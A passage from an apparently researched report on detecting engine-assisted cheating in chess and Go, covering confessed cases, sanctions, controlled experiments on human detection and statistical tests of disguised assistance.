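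They also describe how a careful cheat would defeat the method by answering obvious moves quickly, thinking longer about difficult ones, avoiding some of the engine's first choices, and making a few larger mistakes. They conclude that automatic detection may never be feasible because of false positives. Their tools helped catch one player in an online tournament, who then admitted cheating. The method can therefore direct an investigator to a real cheat, but there is no record of how many honest players it would have flagged in the same tournament.

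### A test on a confessed case

In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional in South Korea beat one of the country's top players in an online tournament and later admitted using an AI program during the game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) used the case to test a measure called the Human-AI Gap. The researchers had the engine Leela Zero pick a move in each position, then subtracted the win rate after the player's move from the win rate after the engine's. A gap of zero means the player did as well as the engine.

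They calculated the gap for the player's first 50 moves in each of 52 professional matches. It averaged 1.02 percentage points in the match with AI help and 2.35 in the other 51. The difference was statistically significant (one-tailed p < 0.001). The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.31, so the averages differed by about a third of a standard deviation.

That difference is small for judging single moves. The study's rank test implies that a randomly chosen move from the assisted match lost less than one from the other matches only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The medians were also close, at 0.60 and 0.75 percentage points. Most of the improvement in the average therefore came from avoiding large mistakes, and the variance of the gap was about a quarter of its usual size. Counting how often a player chose the engine's move would miss much of this improvement.

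An official would need to know how often the same player would have a match this good without assistance. The player's ordinary moves had a standard deviation of 4.30 points, so averages of 50 moves should have a standard deviation of about 0.61. The assisted match was therefore about 2.2 standard deviations better than usual. If those averages followed a bell curve, about one honest match in 70 would be at least this good, and there would be a roughly even chance of seeing one or more in 51 matches. The real distribution is skewed and games differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide. They still suggest much weaker evidence than the p-value does, because the p-value tests whether the two sets of moves have the same average, not how often an honest match is this good.

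Using win rates may also exaggerate the benefit of AI help. When one side is winning easily, even a poor move changes the win rate only slightly. If the AI gave the player an early lead, the later moves would have produced smaller win-rate gaps whoever chose them.

Shin and colleagues tested only one confessed case, and they already knew which match involved help. Their result supports the idea that the gap responds to real AI assistance, but it gives no estimate of how many cheats the measure would miss or honest players it would flag.

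### When honest players learn from engines

The opening is also where honest professionals have changed the most. In a separate part of their study, Shin and colleagues measured the gap in about 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. It barely changed in the months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when players could study the program's moves but not its calculations. The gap fell markedly after October 2017, when open-source engines let players see win rates and likely continuations for any move they tried.

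Almost all of the improvement came in the first 50 moves. The researchers saw none between moves 51 and 140, where positions vary too much for players to memorise. Professionals who had no access to the engines during military service did not improve, which supports the explanation that the others had learned from the engines.

This learning changes how honest players play, so an investigator who compared a modern opening with games from 2014 might mistake home study for live help. The player who confessed had only turned professional in 2020, so the other 51 matches were recent enough to avoid most of this problem. Judging someone with a longer career would require a more careful comparison.

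BlindGroup, another contributor to the Metta thread, pointed out that recent games may include undetected cheating, while games from before strong engines are almost certainly free of it but increasingly out of date. BlindGroup suggested collecting new games from players under observation, which would be expensive but would solve both problems.

KataGo HumanSL accounts for the change in style with two settings for each amateur rank. One imitates players from before the wide adoption of openings from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and the other imitates players from afterwards. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* used the older setting because its Go records dated from around 2017. An investigator would also have to choose between the settings, and the wrong one could give an honest player's modern opening a misleadingly low probability.

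Restricting the test to the middle of the game, as the league did with Metta, reduces the effect of memorised openings, but it cannot remove the effect of everything players learn. Fairbairn suggested that someone who studied one consistent engine intensively might start to imitate its style without understanding it. The research on professionals found little sign of such learning after move 50, but it measured quality of play, not similarity to a particular engine.

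### What decided the professional cases

In professional cases where the basis for the decision is known, confessions and physical evidence have mattered more than statistics. In the case that Shin and colleagues studied, play resembling an engine's prompted the inquiry. *Go player cheated using AI* (Park, 2020) reports that the opponent raised the allegation. Lim, a reporter for the Asia Business Daily, adds that the Korea Baduk Association and the national team asked AI experts to analyse the game record. The player then admitted in interviews with officials to getting help, which settled the inquiry, and the association imposed a one-year suspension.

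A South Korean court ruled on a more elaborate scheme in 2020. Lee's *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment* describes how a player at a qualifying tournament for professionals filmed the board with a hidden camera. An accomplice at a nearby internet café entered the moves into Leela Zero and relayed the next five or six moves through a wireless earphone. The court, which could identify the equipment, the accomplice and the program, gave the player a suspended one-year prison sentence and 120 hours of community service.

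In March 2022, Global Times reported that the Chinese Weiqi Association had banned the professional Liu Ruizhi for a year for using an AI program in an online qualifier. Each player needed a supervisor present, and the association said that Liu's had failed in their duties. It announced the ban on the day of the match but did not explain how it had established the offence, so the case is not evidence for or against statistical detection.

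In February 2025 the association gave Qin Siyue the heaviest of these sporting bans, eight years. Referees had caught the 18-year-old professional with a phone during a routine check at the Chinese team championship on 15 December 2024. According to Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025), the association reviewed video and took statements from referees, players and staff. It found that she had hidden the phone in the venue early that morning and used an AI program during her game.

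Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025) adds that Chinese media reported a 73% match between her moves and an AI's. This figure means little unless we know which engine was used and how many of its top choices counted as a match. In Uberdude's comparison games, 73% would be ordinary if any of Leela's top three choices counted, but higher than any player's rate if only its first choice did. Her win rate had also risen from 39% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, which could reflect either AI help or rapid improvement. Officials did not have to decide which, because they had evidence from the phone, the video and the witnesses.

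### Cameras and enforcement

The commission in the Metta case advised the European Go Federation to adopt stricter rules for online tournaments, and suggested recording players on camera and keeping the footage for review. Such footage gives officials evidence that doesn't depend on the moves, and it may discourage cheating.

The evidence for deterrence is mostly anecdotal. One European Go teacher, writing in 2026, estimated that about half the students at an online school had used an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so regularly. The games had no prizes and did not affect ratings. The teacher said organisers had largely stopped acting on suspicions because they expected accusations to cause a public row and fail on appeal, so threats of punishment did little to deter cheating. But cheating seemed to disappear from important pandemic tournaments that required a camera,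 even though a determined player could easily have got around the camera.

The estimates rest on one person's judgment of which games looked suspicious, supported by some private confessions. The camera tournaments also differed from the school's games in prestige and in who entered, so the cameras may not explain all of the improvement. A fairer test would assign cameras at random to some matches in the same league and compare the quality of play with and without them.

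If the teacher's estimate is even roughly right, the base rate of cheating at the school was far higher than Regan's figures for online chess. If one player in 10 cheats, a z-score of 3 or more on a validated test would give odds of up to about 82 to 1 that a player had cheated, compared with 15 to 1 if one in 50 cheats. Go still lacks such a test, and cameras that deter most cheats would lower the base rate again.

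The teacher's explanation of why students cheated makes the effect of cameras more plausible. Most had not planned to cheat, but got stuck on a difficult move when an engine was already running on their second monitor. A few used the engine to avoid looking incompetent, and played only moves that lost less than a chosen number of points. A camera that shows the player's eyes and desk makes this casual cheating riskier and more awkward, but it would do much less to stop someone willing to hide an earphone and recruit an accomplice.

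## Controlled tests in which the cheaters are known

Disputed cases leave out the cheaters nobody caught. In an experiment, the researchers decide who gets help, so they can count both the cheaters a judge misses and the honest players a judge accuses. Two teams, one in Australia and one in Spain, have run such experiments with chess players, mainly to learn how well people notice engine help.

### A tournament with assigned cheats

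David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, ran a small online tournament with a graduate student, Jordan von Hippel, who describes it in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*. Eight anonymous players rated between 1700 and 2300 each played every other player twice, with 20 minutes per player plus 20 seconds per move. Their 56 games gave the researchers 112 records, one for each player in each game.

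Before a game, the researchers told some players that they would be cheating in that round. During the game, the researchers sent these players Stockfish's top suggestions at moments they judged critical, much as Feller's helpers had done at the 2010 Olympiad. The players could ignore the suggestions, and sometimes did to avoid detection.

Players earned money for each point they scored, which gave everyone a reason to cheat well and to catch others. After the tournament, players could file a complaint about any of their games. A correct complaint gave the accuser one point and took 1.5 points from the cheat, while a false one took one point from the accuser. Complaining therefore raised the accuser's score on average only if the opponent was more likely than not to have cheated. Cheats who were caught lost more than a win was worth, so they had good reason to be subtle.

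Smerdon gave the main results in a podcast interview, which Pedro Pinhata summarises in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*. The players' accusations were right 69% of the time. Smerdon compared this with 50% for chance, but random accusations would be right half the time only if half of the records involved help. The 69% also leaves out the cheats that players missed, so a player who accused only the most obvious cheat and overlooked six others would have been right 100% of the time.

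The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made in the game, whether or not the opponent was cheating. Players were no more suspicious when their opponents used more engine moves or when the rating gap was larger. Smerdon suspects that people blame cheating for their own bad play. Suspicion could also cause bad play, since players who thought they were facing a cheat played worse in that game and for the rest of the tournament. Most of them described feeling powerless.

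The cheaters also played worse on the moves they had to find themselves. They did better overall in the games where they had help, but Smerdon attributed the improvement to the engine's moves and said the players were distracted and felt a bit guilty the rest of the time.

This distraction could hide a cheat from a statistical test. Suppose a player normally matches the engine on half of 22 usable moves, or 11 per game. Three engine moves would raise the expected total to 12.5. If distraction lowers the match rate on the other 19 moves to 45%, the expected total falls to about 11.6, and almost two-thirds of the excess over 11 disappears. Studies in which one engine secretly helps another, such as *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026), leave this effect out.

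Regan listed Smerdon's experiment among the possible demonstrations for an October 2024 talk, *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, but his slides give no scores for it. A rough calculation suggests that if each player had three engine moves in each of seven games, with no distraction, Regan's match test would give each player an expected z-score of about 1.7 over those games. That is too low even to support other evidence under FIDE's rules, and it assumes that Regan already knew which games to test. For the assisted games of all eight players together, the expected score would be about 4.8, so the test could show that the group had help but could not identify any one cheat. With the distraction in the example above, the two scores would fall to about 0.6 and 1.8.

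### How well outsiders judged the same games

For the second experiment, the researchers chose 72 of the 112 records, balanced between assisted and unassisted play, and put them in an online survey in eight languages. Each participant judged seven games. For each game, they decided whether a player had cheated, estimated the probability of cheating, and rated their confidence. They saw the moves, a graph of the engine's evaluations, the time spent on each move, and the players' ratings, which the researchers had shifted by up to 50 points. They could also analyse the games with their own engine.

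More than 10,000 people tried the survey, according to von Hippel. Chessable, the chess education company that supported the research, puts the number at 6,769 players from 140 countries in its report on a conference talk by Smerdon. Pinhata writes that more than 4,000 participants verified their ratings and that the average accuracy was around 54%, or about 3.8 correct answers out of seven, compared with an average of 3.5 from flipping a coin.

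Stronger players did somewhat better, but years of play made the most difference. Even players with more than ten years' experience were right only 58% of the time. Caruana, one of the podcast's hosts, got three out of seven. This is poor evidence about his ability, because someone with a true accuracy of 58% would score three or lower about a third of the time.

Forty-five people on the survey's leaderboard had perfect scores, but this could be due to luck. Someone guessing by coin flip has a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven right, so 10,000 such guessers would produce about 78 perfect scores, and 6,769 would produce about 53.

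The average of 54% could describe very different judges. People who flag 70% of cheats and 62% of honest players are right 54% of the time on a balanced set of games, but they accuse most of the honest players. People who flag 20% of cheats and 12% of honest players are equally accurate. Their accusations are better evidence, but they miss 80% of cheats. Von Hippel planned to separate correct detections from false accusations, and that would show which kind of judge is more common.

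The researchers also planned to compare confidence with accuracy, but von Hippel's article and the later summaries don't include a result. Smerdon said only that a few very strong players greatly overestimate their ability to spot cheats. Overconfidence is therefore a plausible problem among experts, but an arbiter can't infer from this whether to trust a confident accuser more than a hesitant one. It is also unclear from these accounts which of the graphs and ratings helped people and which misled them. Chessable reported that the analysis was still under way and that Smerdon hoped to present it in September 2025.

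Players in the tournament were right 69% of the time and survey participants only 54%, even though the survey participants could use an engine. But the tournament players chose which games to complain about, whereas survey participants had to give a verdict on all seven. Smerdon also pointed out that the participants saw seven unrelated games and could not follow one player through an event. With an engine they could check how good the moves were, but they still had to guess how well an honest player would have done in those positions.

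With thousands of participants, the small margin above 50% is unlikely to be due to lucky guesses. However, all of them judged the same 72 records, which came from eight players and one pair of helpers. More participants would make the average for those games more precise, but would not show how well it applies to other cheats.

### Players who did not expect an engine

In *La percepción de ajedrecistas expertos sobre las trampas en ajedrez online*, Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez (2025) tested stronger players who did not know that the experiment was about cheating. They recruited 24 men rated between 2100 and 2500, mostly friends and contacts of one of the researchers, and paired them for two online games each, with ten minutes per player plus five seconds per move.

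In every pair, one player had no help and the other had help from an engine. Some assisted players could use the engine throughout the game. The others could consult the researchers up to three times per game, as long as they had at least two minutes left, and each time received Stockfish 15's best move and its evaluation of the position. The researchers told the assisted players to make sure they won and did not require them to hide the help.

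After the games, the researchers asked each player whether the opponent might have had outside help. All 12 unassisted players had faced somebody with access to an engine, but only one reported any suspicion. Two others mentioned moves that seemed artificial or machine-like, then concluded that the opponent had probably played alone.

Most of the unassisted players overestimated their opponent's rating. They had noticed the strong play but put it down to skill, because the opponents' new accounts did not show their real ratings. Sánchez García and Laíz Ibáñez think it very plausible that the players would have noticed a mismatch between play and rating if they had known the real ratings. Regan's test makes the same comparison using an honest baseline, which the players did not have.

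The assisted players were more suspicious, although none of their opponents had an engine. Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García report in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* that most players with unrestricted help initially assumed their opponents probably had an engine too, and most of those with three consultations thought their opponents might have some kind of computer help. One player with unrestricted help began to wonder when his opponent thought for a long time and then made a very bad pawn move. He said he imagined strange things only because he knew he himself could cheat.

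Other players with unrestricted help correctly concluded that their opponents had none, because the opponents made early mistakes, fell behind or moved too fast to be consulting an engine. Players with three consultations found it harder to tell whether their opponents had help. One player suggested moving quickly, so that an opponent who was using an engine would run short of time.

Players' suspicions therefore depended more on their beliefs about the experiment than on the moves. The unassisted players trusted the university researchers to give everyone the same conditions, so they hardly considered cheating. The assisted players also assumed equal conditions, and concluded that their opponents might have engines too. Two games often gave the unassisted players and those with three consultations too little evidence to correct a wrong starting assumption.

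The same difference may explain why bad play had opposite effects on suspicion in the two experiments. In Spain, players who felt they were playing badly did not suspect their opponents. One thought his opponent had found good moves by luck. Smerdon's players knew that some of their opponents were cheating, so they could blame cheating when a game went wrong. However, the Spanish evidence comes from interviews, and only one of the 12 players was suspicious, too few to measure how suspicion varied with mistakes.

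In group discussions afterwards, the Spanish players said that in ordinary games they become suspicious of sudden changes in the quality of an opponent's play, very even move times, and results far above the opponent's rating. Some said they were more suspicious of children and of players from certain countries, especially India. Another participant offered an innocent explanation, that Indian players often train to a very high level before they start competing. Their ratings would then lag behind their strength, which is also a known source of false alarms in Regan's test. One player said that a high rating makes cheating easier, because nobody doubts a perfect game by a grandmaster rated 2700.

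### What the cheats did with their help

Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García report that players with unrestricted engine access won all their games except one, which they drew. Some called the engine "addictive". It made them more confident but less able to think independently and calculate precisely, much like the distraction Smerdon found.

Players limited to three engine consultations mostly saved them for sharp positions, where one correct move could change the game. Some waited until they felt the opponent was getting the better position. They trusted the engine completely. One player misheard a suggestion, said aloud that the move seemed doubtful, and played it anyway. Others played moves they later said they would never choose in a real game.

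These players generally found the engine's evaluation more useful than its suggested move. They received only one move, without the continuation that justified it, so the suggestion could be confusing and sometimes made them nervous. A player who knows the evaluation can decide whether to press for a win or defend, and then look for a move in their own style. This kind of help would be harder to detect by counting moves that match the engine's, since the player might never copy an engine move.

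The overall impression from interviews was that three consultations per game helped but did not give a large advantage. The researchers do not give the group's results. All the participants agreed that after 200 or 300 games they would use the help much better and would adapt their style to it.

### What 69% would mean outside the experiment

If half of the records in Smerdon's tournament involved help, an accusation with 69% accuracy multiplied the odds of cheating by 69/31, or about 2.2. If one online player in 50 cheats, as Regan estimates, about one such accusation in 23 would be right. For in-person chess, where he estimates one cheat in 5,000 players, about one in 2,200 would be right. Even if one player in ten were cheating, four accusations out of five would be false. By comparison, a z-score of 2.50 or more can multiply the odds by up to 161.

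A typical survey participant's judgement would be even weaker evidence. If people are right 54% of the time about both cheats and honest players, an accusation raises the probability that an online player is cheating from 2% to about 2.3%.

Real accusers might do better than this if they accused only in the clearest cases when they thought cheating was rare. The unassisted players in Spain were slow to suspect anyone, but 11 out of 12 also failed to notice actual assistance.

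In *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Regan objects that many findings about human decisions come from simulated conditions with fewer than 100 people, whose own goals may differ from those of the test. He prefers large collections of games from real competition, though these rarely come with a record of who cheated and when. Smerdon's payments partly address the concern about goals, but his study had only eight players. The Spanish players had only a prize draw for online subscriptions as an incentive, and their fast games left little time to study an opponent's moves.

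Neither experiment tested experienced cheaters. Smerdon accepts that people may get better at cheating over time, though he thinks it would still be very difficult to play at one's true level while waiting for the next engine move. Someone who had cheated in hundreds of games might be less distracted, choose better moments to ask for help, and play more consistently without it. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same assisted players over many games and check whether they became harder to detect.

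## Simulations of light and disguised assistance

The cheats in the Australian and Spanish experiments had little practice, and nobody asked them to evade a statistical test. A simulation can show what a better-prepared cheat might achieve, because a computer can play a million games with each cheating strategy. Lipton (2014), in *The Problem of Catching Chess Cheaters*, treats detection as a game between the cheat and the detector, in which the detector cannot assume the cheat uses any particular strategy.

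### How cheats can hide their help

The simplest disguise is to take less help. Match counts and average errors are calculated over every usable move, so a few assisted moves change them little. If a player gets one engine move in a game with 22 usable moves, the match rate can rise by at most 4.5 percentage points. The average error may change more, since an engine move that prevents a 300-centipawn blunder lowers the game's average by about 14 centipawns.

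A cheat can also play moves other than the engine's first choice. Lipton describes two strategies, picking at random from the engine's top three moves and picking at random from all moves the engine scores above some cutoff. The first would match the engine's top choice on only a third of moves, fewer than the 39% Regan expects from an honest player rated 1400, but it plays badly whenever only one move is good. The cutoff strategy avoids that problem and still keeps the match rate low. However, every move it plays is close to the best, so the average error will look too small for a weak player.

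Consulting several engines has a similar effect. Lipton (2022), in *Cheating at Chess*, imagines a cheat who checks the top moves of six programs, so that the moves played would match any one reference engine less often. Average error is again harder to disguise, because a move that one strong engine ranks first seldom gets a poor evaluation from another.

An accomplice may only need to signal that the current position contains an exceptional move. Strong grandmasters say this would be enough for them to find the move themselves. In a reply under Lipton's post, Regan agreed with Anand's estimate that one such signal per game is worth about 150 rating points. The moves would still be human, but the player would show unusually good judgment about when to think hard.

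Cheats can disguise their timing too. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million online games to predict human moves, thinking times and resignations. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones, so they account for about half of the variation. A cheat could use such a program to decide how long to wait before playing each engine move, which would defeat a simple check for even move times. The imitation isn't perfect, though, and some of Allie's human opponents noticed that it took a long time to play when only one move was reasonable.

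Humanlike timing also weakens tests that combine several kinds of evidence. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, adds the z-score for move quality to an independent z-score for online behaviour, such as timing and window switches, and divides the sum by √2. Two scores of 3.5 then give 4.95. If the cheat's online behaviour looks ordinary, the second score is 0 and the combined score falls to 2.47, below the 3.5 for the moves alone.

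### Engines that play like people

In 2013 a reader of Regan's post *Littlewood's Law* imagined a program that had studied all of a player's games and could play in the player's style at any chosen strength. The player could use it to fake gradual improvement. Regan replied that an undeveloped part of his model could do that, and called the idea "Randomized Bob+200".

Programs that imitate human play have since become much better. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a family of neural networks called Maia on games by players with different ratings, from 1100 to 1900. Maia's lowest accuracy at predicting human moves was 46%, equal to the highest they measured for any version of Stockfish or of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Even when a human makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than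 a quarter of the time, according to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*.

The newest member of the family is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built on a network that processes the board as 64 separate squares. They compared it with earlier programs on the same 884,049 positions from online games:

| Program | Human moves predicted correctly |
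|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| Allie with search (2024) | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

No program could reach 100%, because people of the same strength choose different moves in the same position.

Early human-like programs were too weak to help a good player. Jacob, Wu and colleagues made them stronger in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) by adding a search that looks for better moves but penalizes those a human probably wouldn't play. With a suitable penalty, the Maia model for players rated 1900 predicted 54.3% of their moves, up from 53.2%. With some settings, the program won more than 90% of games against the original model and still predicted human moves better than it did. In Go, the same approach raised the share of professional moves predicted from 57.8% to 58.5%.

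Allie uses a related search, which looks further ahead in positions where a human would think longer. Against Lichess opponents rated about 2500, it performed at 2528. For Go, KataGo's release notes describe a setting that plays very strongly, possibly a little above the best humans, and keeps some human style. Monroe and colleagues also used their design to add over 100 rating points to Leela, which later beat Stockfish in several tournaments. But the strong Leela and the human-like Maia-3 are separate networks, so this result is not an example of one program that is both superhuman and convincingly human.

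Human-like engines weaken tests that look for an unnatural style, such as strange moves or frequent agreement with Stockfish. They are less effective against tests of how well someone plays, because the help is useful only if it makes the player better. If a cheat uses a program that plays like a human 200 rating points stronger, the match rate rises by about 3 percentage points on Regan's figures. A match test would then need around 6,300 moves, or nearly 290 games, to reach an expected z-score of 5. The player's rating would have risen to fit the new level of play long before then.

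A user in the Go forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x* suggested using the human-like model to detect cheats, by flagging players who match its predictions more often than a real human would. This could catch someone who always plays the model's most likely move, because real players often don't. It would fail against a cheat who picks moves at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, as one version of Allie does.

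### What one or two moves are worth

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured the value of light help. Two copies of Stockfish, each limited to a rating of 1500, played each other while a third copy, set to 3190, monitored the game and could choose a few of White's moves. Keren averaged each result over a million games, so chance errors are below 0.001.

To decide whether to step in before each White move, the helper estimates White's expected score after a typical move by the weak player and after its own best move. In Keren's simpler policy, it steps in whenever the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. In the better policy, it also estimates how much it could gain by saving its help for later, and steps in only if the gain now is large enough in comparison. It learned the value of waiting from 100,000 stored games.

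| Assisted moves allowed | Random moves | Fixed threshold | Compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

White scored 0.515 without help, so a single random engine move added nothing. Five random moves added only 0.07, while one well-timed move added 0.19. In rating terms, five random moves were worth about 50 points, one well-timed move about 140, and two well-timed moves about 255. The figure for one well-timed move is close to Anand's 150, but this may be a coincidence because he was talking about hints to grandmasters.

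Better timing could increase the gain further. Keren tried a version that continued each game in two ways, once with help at the chosen moment and once with help at the next suitable moment, and kept the better result. White's score rose to 0.743. A real cheat could not try both continuations, but the result suggests that the policy does not always choose the best moment.

All of these games are between engines, and the weak engine differs from a human rated 1500 in at least two ways. First, it makes better use of an advantage. Keren compared the engine games with human games on Lichess. When White's estimated expected score at move 30 was 0.75, the engine went on to average 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The average gap across all the positions compared was about 0.08. After subtracting this, Keren estimates that humans would score 0.63 with help on one well-timed move and 0.51 without it, which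 is still a gain of about 85 rating points. Even this may be too high, because the gap is wider for large advantages, which are what good help produces.

The simulated players also make mistakes differently from humans. When set to a lower strength, Stockfish sometimes chooses an inferior move at random, and a helper may find such errors unusually easy to correct. The simulated helper can also sample the weak player's likely moves before deciding whether to step in, whereas a human accomplice would have to guess them. Repeating the experiment with two copies of Maia would make the mistakes more realistic, but it would still leave out the distraction that made Smerdon's cheats play worse when choosing their own moves.

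### Moving the good moves around

Keren's helper saves its moves for when they matter most. Turk and Polson ask whether a test could use this timing as evidence. They first prove that tests based on the usual totals cannot do so.

If we keep every position in a player's game but swap the quality of two moves, an engine match in an easy position can become a miss while a miss in a hard position becomes a match. The number of matches stays the same. The expected number of matches and the variance in Regan's model also stay the same, because both depend only on the positions, so the z-score cannot change. The average centipawn loss doesn't change either, because it is calculated from the same errors.

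Their remedy is to measure whether accuracy rises just after difficulty does. They draw the game as a path on a graph, with difficulty on one axis and move quality on the other. If good moves tend to follow difficult positions, the path keeps turning in the same direction and encloses an area, which mathematicians call the Lévy area. If c is the difficulty of each position and q is the quality of the move, the area is approximately

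A = ½ × sum of (previous c × current q − current c × previous q)

In a four-move example, only the second position is hard, with difficulty 1, and the others have difficulty 0. Good moves have a quality of 1 and poor moves have a quality of 0. The formula then reduces to half the difference between the quality of the third move and that of the first.

| Player | Move 1 | Move 2 (hard) | Move 3 | Move 4 | Good moves | Area |
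|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | poor | good | poor | 2 | 0 |
| B | poor | poor | good | good | 2 | +½ |
| C | poor | good | poor | good | 2 | 0 |

All three players make two good moves, so a simple count cannot separate them. The area picks out player B, who improves just after the hard position, but misses player C, who finds the good move in the hard position itself, where a cheat would most want help. One of the six areas in the full test, the one between difficulty and the running number of engine matches, does respond to matches in hard positions. But in the simulations, nearly all of the detection came from the area between difficulty and quality.

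The proof is correct, but it covers only totals that ignore where each match occurred, not counts that give more credit for improbable matches. Suppose a game has ten easy positions, each with a 90% chance of a match, and ten hard ones, each with a 10% chance. A typical honest player makes nine easy matches and one hard one. A cheat who makes five of each also has ten matches, so both have an ordinary z-score of 0. If each match is weighted by the chance that the player would have missed it, the honest player's z-score is still 0, but the cheat's is 3.7. Regan's model already supplies the probabilities for this calculation, which does not need the order of the moves. None of the three detectors that Turk and Polson compare is a weighted count like this.

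It is also unclear how much a perfectly hidden cheater would gain. If their errors are the same size as an honest player's but occur in different positions, they lose as many centipawns in total. They benefit only if the errors come where they matter less, for example when the game is already won.

### Evidence that allows repeated checking

The second part of Turk and Polson's proposal covers the case where officials check a player after every game. With an ordinary z-score, each new check adds another chance of a false alarm. An honest player's running score would pass any fixed threshold if the record grew long enough.

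The method gives each game a factor that depends on how unusual its pattern is compared with honest games. A game in the middle of the honest range has a factor of 0.64, and a game more unusual than 99% of honest games has a factor of about 4.5. The official starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by each new game's factor, and flags the player if the score ever reaches 100.

For an honest player, the average factor is at most 1, so the product behaves like the money of a gambler whose bets are fair or slightly unfavourable. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, however long they play and whenever they stop. The chance of ever flagging an honest player is likewise at most 1%, no matter how often officials check.

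Turk and Polson follow one simulated cheater through twelve games. Six of the games reduced the product. Almost all of its growth came from two very unusual games, the fourth and the tenth, which each multiplied it by nearly 18. It reached 173 after the tenth.

This guarantee applies to each player separately. Turk and Polson write that officials could monitor any number of players without a correction, but a 1% limit allows up to ten false alarms among 1,000 honest players. If one in-person player in 5,000 cheats, as Regan estimates, a threshold of 100 could flag up to 50 honest players for each cheat. Averaging the products of many players gives a valid test of whether anyone cheated, but it doesn't identify the cheat.

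A higher threshold would fix this but would require more games. Making false alarms as rare as at z = 5 would take a threshold of about 3.5 million. With heavy help, the simulated product grew by a typical factor of 1.37 per game, so reaching it would take around 48 games, compared with 15 for a threshold of 100.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate baseline of honest play. In the simulations, Turk and Polson estimated this baseline from 800 honest games. They warn that innocent games could look unusual if a player improves, tries new openings or plays under a different time limit.

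### How the test performed on simulated cheats

Turk and Polson generated games of 40 moves by drawing numbers for difficulty and quality, without playing any chess. Their formula for quality was

quality = (1 − θ) × (−difficulty now) + θ × (1.4 × difficulty one move earlier) + random noise

The number θ sets the amount of help. At 0, the player is honest and plays worse in harder positions, while at 1, the player is fully assisted and plays better one move after a hard position. The simulation kept overall match rates similar so the test had to rely on timing. It ran 400 matches of up to 60 games at each level of help.

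| Level of help | θ | Share of cheats flagged within 60 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Subtle | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Mild | 0.30 | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 46% |
| Heavy | 0.70 | 98% |

With heavy help, detection took a median of 14 games. A single game was weak evidence, because a randomly chosen game with heavy help looked more unusual than a randomly chosen honest game 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

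In another simulation, cheaters received help on a fixed number of moves per game, each just after one of the hardest positions. Over 40 games, the test caught almost none of the cheaters who had help on five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game. It caught 15% of those with help on eight moves, 79% of those with twelve, and all of those with twenty.

Simply counting how often a player's moves match the engine's should work better than the timing test against cheats like these, if they don't hide their extra matches. Suppose a player would have matched the engine on half of the assisted moves anyway. With twelve assisted moves per game, the expected z-score reaches 5 after about seven games. With five, it takes about 40 games, and the timing test still has almost no power by then. The timing test is therefore useful mainly against cheats who deliberately match the engine less often on their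 other moves.

Turk and Polson reach a similar conclusion by comparing two extreme cheats. The first gets a little help on every move. An ordinary test based on match rate and average quality separated these games from honest ones perfectly, while the timing test did little better than chance. The second cheat only rearranges the good moves. Here the ordinary test was no better than chance, while the timing test ranked the assisted game as more unusual 95% of the time. Turk and Polson recommend combining the two tests, which scored 99% against the first cheat and 94% against the second.

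These results are weak evidence about real cheats because the simulation's formula makes assisted players improve one move after a difficult position, and the test measures that same delay. A real player who asks for help would normally use it at once.

Honest chess may contain the same pattern. A player who thinks for 20 minutes in a hard position may work out the next three moves and then play them all accurately. The simulated honest players never plan ahead, since the quality of each move depends only on chance and the difficulty of the current position. The lack of false alarms in 400 simulated matches therefore doesn't show whether the test would wrongly flag real players who plan ahead.

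The simulated players are unrealistic in other ways. Turk and Polson based one on Carlsen's published accuracy, and it matched the engine on 47% of moves, whereas Regan expects 61% from a player rated 2800. The simulated player's z-score on their version of Regan's test was −1.05, though z-scores from a well-fitted test should average 0 for honest players.

Turk and Polson say the natural next step is to study real games, with assisted games added and labelled independently. Nobody appears to have published such a study, or a reply to their argument, since their paper came out in August 2026. They also warn that if the test does not flag a player, officials should not treat that as evidence of innocence, because the test has so little power to detect subtle help.

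### Few moves to win, many games to detect

Keren's results make it possible to compare what a cheat gains from a few assisted moves with how long a match test would take to detect them. The next table assumes 22 usable moves per game and an honest match rate of 40%, roughly what Regan expects from a player rated 1500. The third column assumes that the player would never have found the assisted moves alone, which is the best case for the investigator. The last column assumes that the player would have found 40% of them.

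| Assisted moves per game | Rating gain in Keren's engine games | Games for an expected z of 5, best case | Games if the player would have found 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 140 | 132 | 367 |
| 2 | about 255 | 33 | 92 |
| 3 | about 275 | 15 | 41 |
| 4 | about 385 | 8 | 23 |

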